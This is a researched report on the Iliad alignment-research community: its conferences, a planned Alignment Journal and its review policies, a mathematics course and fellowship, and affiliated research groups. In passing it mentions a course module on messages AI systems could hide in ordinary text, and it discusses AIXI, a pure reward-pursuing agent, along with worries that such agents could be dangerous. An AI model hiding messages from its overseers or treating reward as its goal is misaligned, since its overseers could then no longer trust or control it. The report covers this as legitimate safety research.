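Abram Demski's "Communication & Trust" is about whether an agent would want to rewrite its own way of making decisions. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver can predict that the traveller will pay once they reach town. A traveller who reconsiders in town sees no reason to pay, and so would benefit from changing that habit beforehand. An agent using updateless decision theory avoids this problem by following the policy that looked best before it observed anything. Demski defines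 "fair" problems as those that penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He proves that, in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gives conditions under which that trust is justified.

Daniel Herrmann, who signed the reviewer abstract, warned that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". He thought the definition of fairness might be more useful than the theorems. Herrmann had led the agent foundations track in 2024, so he knew the subject far better than a randomly chosen submitter would. He also belonged to the same small group of researchers as many of the authors.

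In the third paper, Aryeh Brill modelled a predictor with limited capacity, which it can divide between circuits for single tasks and general circuits that take up more capacity but help with every task. Below a certain capacity, the predictor does best by using only single-task circuits, and above it general circuits suddenly appear. The reviewer, Rif A. Saurous, pointed out that the model doesn't include any learning and that it is unclear which parameter values are realistic.

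### The Alignment Journal

Riedel now runs the Alignment Journal with Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency. They and their colleagues preferred a journal to another conference because a journal can publish all year, can draw reviewers from neighbouring fields, and doesn't require them to organise an event.

According to the Alignment Journal's launch announcement in summer 2026, the editors had begun inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Web searches have found no confirmation that submissions opened, and no paper published by the journal.

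Eight senior editors decide on scholarly matters, while Riedel and MacKinlay handle operations and strategy. The senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, both listed as speakers for the first ILIAD. They also include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford, none of whom appears on the published lists of ILIAD speakers and attendees. This is some evidence that the journal is reaching the academics the Proceedings were meant to attract. The seven advisers include Geoffrey Irving; Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center; and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on AI safety at OpenAI.

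The journal is legally part of Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind the PIBBSS research fellowship, which acts as its fiscal sponsor. In practice, it is not separate from Iliad either. According to the announcement, Iliad is another project of the same organisation and has given the journal significant operational support. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with smaller support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research. The editors expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit eventually.

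The editors want papers whose main claim "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a formal framework or a precise conceptual argument. They also welcome negative results, and experiments that test such a claim. A paper must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with reports of findings from inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish.

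The journal is stricter than the Proceedings and accepts surveys only if they offer a deep synthesis. In 2025 Riedel told a prospective author, Jonas Hallgren, that the Proceedings editors asked whether a topic was worth studying and whether another venue could review it substantially better. They preferred an imperfect review to none, and would have welcomed a paper that simply collected definitions of "agent".

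| Feature | Proceedings, 2025 | Alignment Journal, as planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | one deadline, before the conference | all year |
| Pay per review | $200 or $400 | roughly $500 to $2,000 |
| Pay for the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 suggested |
| Time allowed | two months for the whole review | four weeks for a first report, with a bonus for speed |
| Reviewers' names | secret unless they sign the abstract | public by default once the editors accept a paper |
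| Publication elsewhere | allowed | preprints only, though authors may submit expanded versions of conference papers |

The journal keeps the reviewer abstract, the private discussion, the open licence and the public list of papers under review. It also lets researchers nominate themselves as reviewers. The editors have dropped a 2025 idea of letting authors update papers after publication, so the published version will be final.

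Under one suggested pay scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 per page, double that for excellent work, and $100 for each week saved. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. The editors think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since they estimate a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

### Objections and the editors' answers

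The editors of the Proceedings ruled out public comments on their website because they lacked moderators. A reader who posts as plex asked them to at least link to forum posts where people could discuss the papers. Riedel said they might do this if a paper's author agreed, but did not want to judge which online discussions deserved attention.

The journal's editors acknowledge a more serious drawback of private reviewing, which is that a reviewer can be lazy or unfairly block a good paper without anyone outside finding out. The editors accept this risk because people argue more honestly in private and junior reviewers need protection from reprisals. Publishing reviewers' names after acceptance helps only with accepted papers, so an unfair rejection would still be hard to detect.

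The editors raised most of the objections to payment themselves. Reviewers may dispute the editor's judgement of their work, editors may favour friends, and other academics may suspect a scheme for pocketing charitable money. Some people cannot take the money, including most staff of UK AISI and foreign students on certain visas. The editors would let reviewers direct their fee to a charity, though they admit this is a weaker incentive, and they are prepared to scrap payments if the effects are bad.

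The Alignment Journal's tentative policy, set out in its post on AI, allows authors, reviewers and editors to use AI. They remain responsible for what they write, and reviewers must disclose their use. The editors may also supply an AI-written report on each paper, which reviewers would see only after submitting their own, so that it does not influence their first impressions.

The best evidence the editors cite comes from AAAI-26, a large AI conference whose organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review. Survey respondents rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in spotting technical errors. Their most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Models have improved a lot since then, but two of the journal's three criteria depend on that kind of judgement.

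The editors do not plan to ban AI-written papers. They may run detectors on new submissions, because text that is obviously AI-generated still tends to be low quality, but they would treat a positive result only as a reason to look more closely. They expect the correlation between AI-generated text and low quality to reverse once AI writes better than people.

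## What training programmes and research groups are connected with the conferences?

Iliad also tries to bring more mathematicians into alignment research, who could then attend the conferences or write for the journal. It offers them a three-step route: a month-long course called the Iliad Intensive, a research fellowship of about three months, and help finding funding for a project or a new research group. The Intensive first ran in April 2026, and there is no public record yet of anyone completing all three steps.

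### From a residency to a course and a fellowship

Iliad's first programme was a six-week residency in London, planned with PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence) for January and February 2026. According to PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026*, the two organisations mainly wanted doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Each resident would work with a mentor and leave with a research proposal rather than a finished paper. The call listed 35 possible research directions, including computational mechanics, causality and voting theory, and marked 20 as already fairly well developed.

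Iliad would then help residents apply to funders such as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 6 to 24 months of support. It offered advice on the proposal and contact with donors, but did not promise funding.

On 20 February, a week after the residency was due to end, *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* described the two new programmes as "our evolution of" the pilot. The Fellowship replaced a second residency planned for June, whose applicants did not need to reapply. Iliad did not explain why it separated the teaching from the research. One likely reason is that six weeks gives a newcomer very little time to learn the field and write a proposal. Web searches found no count of the residents or record of any funding they won, so it is unclear whether the pilot met its target.

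| Programme | Length | Place | Money for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency, early 2026 | 6 weeks | London | $6,000 to $15,000 in total |
| Intensive | 4 weeks (3 in August 2026) | London or Berkeley | $5,000 in total |
| Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | London, later also the San Francisco Bay Area | $6,000 a month in the September cohort |

### The Intensive

Participants in the Intensive study from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, through lectures, reading, discussion, exercises and coding. Iliad compares the programme to ARENA, a course that teaches the engineering skills for alignment research, but with more mathematics and less coding. Iliad looks for people with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, and accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first cohort. It told one person, who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves some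 linear algebra and real analysis, that this background would probably have been enough for admission in April.

In May 2026 Iliad published the course materials, by about 20 contributors. They consist of 19 one-day modules in five clusters:

- **Alignment** covers how people might want AI systems to behave, how companies currently train models, and when a system can learn the right goal from human judgements.
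- **Learning** is about why deep learning works at all. It includes a day on singular learning theory and another on tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.
- **Abstractions, representations and interpretability** includes computational mechanics and natural latents, as well as practical methods for finding structure inside networks.
- **Agency** covers reinforcement learning (training by reward), ideal agents, agent foundations and world models.
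- **Safety guarantees and their limits** covers debate, messages that AI systems could hide in ordinary text, and the difficulty of proving anything useful about a whole network.

Three of the four mathematical fields from the first ILIAD have a day of their own. Causal incentives does not.

One module is partly about AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives each one a starting weight of

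2^(−K)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore starts with four times the weight of one with a 12-bit program. AIXI adjusts the weights as it makes observations, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward over the long run. Nobody can build it, because no program can work out K for every environment.

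Participants prove that AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, though not necessarily for other actions. Suppose an agent of this kind has a machine with two levers. The left lever pays $0.60 a pull. The right lever either pays $1 a pull or breaks the machine for good, and the agent considers these equally likely. Over a long period, it expects the right lever to pay an average of $0.50 a pull, so it keeps pulling the left one. Its predictions about the left lever are perfect, but it never finds out what the right one does. Participants also prove that AIXI can learn to perform well where learning is possible, which isn't the case when a lever might break the machine.

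The April participants mostly liked the course and recommended it. Iliad acknowledged that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics did not convince everyone. Two readers also debated an argument in Iliad's materials: an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a consistent utility function. One commenter, who had written a post against this argument, was surprised that the materials did not mention the post. The other agreed with the post's point but replied that many real tasks have a measure of success that ranks every outcome, such as profit.

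People outside Iliad have begun to use the materials, which is better evidence of their quality than the testimonials Iliad selected. *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Institute in Toronto in autumn 2026 with room for 60 students, lists the Intensive's curriculum first among its suggested readings. Another commenter had put the materials on the reading list for the Dovetail fellowship and said people there "really liked" them.

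About 16 people took the course in April, 15 in June and 37 in August, according to a post by Iliad's director of education, who also reported that applicants per cohort rose tenfold between April and September, which would mean roughly 400 for September. In the post's summary, the growth is tenfold "per iteration", which would mean about 40,000 by September and is almost certainly a mistake. Iliad scheduled further courses for September, October and November, but no attendance figures for them were found. In 2027 it hopes to run two cohorts a month, one in London and one in the Bay Area.

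### The Fellowship

The first Fellowship ran in London from June to August 2026, in collaboration with Principles of Intelligence. Principles of Intelligence probably had a substantial role, since it advertised for a research manager to take charge of planning, running and evaluating the Fellowship.

The Fellowship is the more selective programme. Iliad mainly wants people at doctoral or postdoctoral level, but says it does not require a doctorate. An AI-generated listing by Effective Altruism wrongly says that a doctorate or postdoc is required. People who do very well in the Intensive can also get in. Like the residency, the autumn Fellowship was meant to end with a research proposal and help finding 6 to 24 months of further funding.

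Iliad had planned one autumn cohort, from 7 September to 4 December. In mid-August Iliad (2026) added three more, starting in October, November and December, saying that "timelines are short" and the field needs new people as soon as possible. The last is due to finish in March 2027. The full route is still slow given that urgency. It takes 10 to 28 months, made up of a month of teaching, three months of fellowship and 6 to 24 months of funded research, plus the wait for a funder's decision.

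Iliad has not named the mentors in its announcements, and web searches have found no published paper by a fellow that resulted from the programme. It is too early to expect much from the autumn cohorts. The summer fellows finished in August, but the director of education wrote that Iliad did not decide what it wanted them to produce until later in the programme.

### The costs of growing quickly

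Iliad also created almost every module of the first Intensive no more than two days before teaching it. The order of the modules often depended on when staff were free rather than on what participants needed to learn first. Iliad's director of education says that management has also struggled to keep up with the arrival of new staff, and that Iliad works this way because the alignment problem is urgent.

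Working quickly let Iliad complete a course within about two months of announcing it, and other teachers could use the materials a month later. But participants, who had given up four weeks to attend, suffered much of the harm from the uneven teaching. Iliad has responded by advertising for a head of teaching, a head of curriculum and someone to look after participants' wellbeing. It also wants to make the written materials good enough that people can learn from them even when the teaching is bad. Using the fellows as teachers eases the staff shortage but takes time from their research.

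Iliad also hopes to automate some research. In mid-2026 it advertised for a software engineer to build tools for this, and for a chief technology officer whose responsibilities would include a "Textbook from the Future". Curriculum writers would also contribute to the textbook, which suggests that Iliad connects it with the course. The advertisement does not explain the project, but the name probably comes from a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which people receive a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. Web searches have found no research produced by Iliad's automated tools.

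### The Carnegie Mellon conferences

Iliad also runs a much smaller yearly conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. According to *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, it planned the third conference for about 35 people on 2 to 6 March 2026. The topics were decision theory, learning theory, abstractions and world models, causality, logical induction (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) and bounded optimality (how well an agent can do with limited computing power).

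ILIAD brings together people who use different mathematics and may need the basics of each other's work explained. Most of those at Carnegie Mellon already work on closely related questions, so they can skip more of the basics. The group there is also small, which makes it easier for two people to talk at length. *Research Reflections* describes several discussions its author had there with Cole Wyeth, who later co-founded the research group AIXI Labs. The discussions brought their views closer together, and they stayed in touch. However, a smaller group of like-minded people is less likely to provide the outside criticism that the Proceedings' editors wanted.

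### Did Iliad create the research groups around it?

Iliad says it incubates research organisations, but does not name them in its advertisement. In April 2026 it described this more modestly as an "ambition" to incubate groups similar to Timaeus and Simplex, neither of which it created.

Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, is older than both the conference and the nonprofit. Its founders began planning it in June 2023, and it started with a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Another organisation, Ashgro, handled its money. The core team consisted of Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel, who was responsible for strategy and outreach. In 2023 the group was already organising meetings on singular learning theory in Berkeley, Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. Timaeus therefore probably influenced ILIAD more than the other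 way round.

Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden have since helped to found Resolution, a larger organisation originally called Sequent. Its founders changed the name two weeks after the launch, after finding a startup with the same name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. They do not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and they worry that recruiting experienced researchers will leave fewer to guide beginners. This makes programmes such as Iliad's more useful but also harder to staff.

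Simplex began in 2024, the year of the first ILIAD. Filan (2024) introduced it as a new organisation that September in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Shai had spent over a decade in neuroscience, and in *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025) he recalled that ChatGPT had made him doubt his understanding of how intelligence works. Riechers turned down a tenure-track post in physics to work on AI.

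The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave Simplex its first funding, and donors later committed another $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August 2025 Simplex also had a grant from the Astera Institute. PIBBSS lists Simplex as a company founded by its alumni and has run a hackathon with it, so PIBBSS has a better claim than Iliad to have helped Simplex start. Simplex's links with Iliad are through individuals. Riechers led a track at the first ILIAD, and Gietelink Oldenziel co-wrote Simplex's first paper on transformers.

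Principia is a research group in London led by Andrew Saxe, who is also a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. It studies neural networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, in the hope of predicting how large ones behave. In early 2026 Principia advertised two or three six-month research posts at $40,000 to $50,000, and was still raising money for longer ones. It works in the London Initiative for Safe AI's office, where Iliad also teaches, but does not mention Iliad in its advertisement.

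AIXI Labs is named after the ideal agent in the Intensive. It acknowledges grants from the UK AISI's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Wyeth also has funding from Coefficient Giving. Principles of Intelligence is the fiscal sponsor of AIXI Labs, so it receives and administers the group's money. It also worked with Iliad on the residency and the first Fellowship. However, neither AIXI Labs nor Principia credits Iliad with founding, funding or incubating it.

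### Could AIXI Labs make AI more dangerous?

The founders of AIXI Labs mainly aim to build a technical case strong enough to persuade leading scientists that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and to develop safeguards. They first study cautious versions of AIXI mathematically, then try to apply the methods to agents built from language models. They think textbook reinforcement learning misses the central problem because it assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption fails if, for example, pulling a lever might permanently break the machine.

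AIXI pursues only reward, so a working approximation could be very dangerous. One commenter asked the group's founders what they would do if their research helped someone build a more capable system of this type. One founder replied that the group did not plan to build such approximations and would, if anything, argue against training language models to be more like AIXI. A second founder conceded that the concern was "not entirely unfounded". Some people would say that researchers who had thought a lot about AIXI or agent foundations went on to play key roles at the companies that build large models, and a startup called Q Labs wants to create AIXI. But the second founder argued that all useful alignment research carries this risk, and that engineers usually achieve a new capability before theorists explain it.

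The founders also plan to publish openly, largely because they doubt there is enough time left for their theory to speed up capabilities. If they are right, there may also be too little time for safeguards based on the same theory to reach real systems. This is less of a problem for their other aim, because a convincing demonstration of danger could influence scientists without anyone first building a new kind of AI.

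Another commenter doubted that AI systems are becoming more like AIXI. AIXI treats reward as the goal, whereas developers use reward as a signal of what they want. They train models mostly on short tasks, where the signal is fairly hard to corrupt, and will move to longer tasks only if the signal still works. If this is right, AIXI is a poor guide to the systems companies will build, which makes the research less useful for safety and less likely to advance capabilities. The founders say they are unsure how closely powerful agents will approach AIXI, or by what route.

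Timaeus acknowledged a similar risk when it started in 2023 and promised to set up ways to manage it. Resolution intends to publish its research by default, but only after reviewing it for possible misuse. The founders of AIXI Labs did not mention such a review in their announcement or replies.
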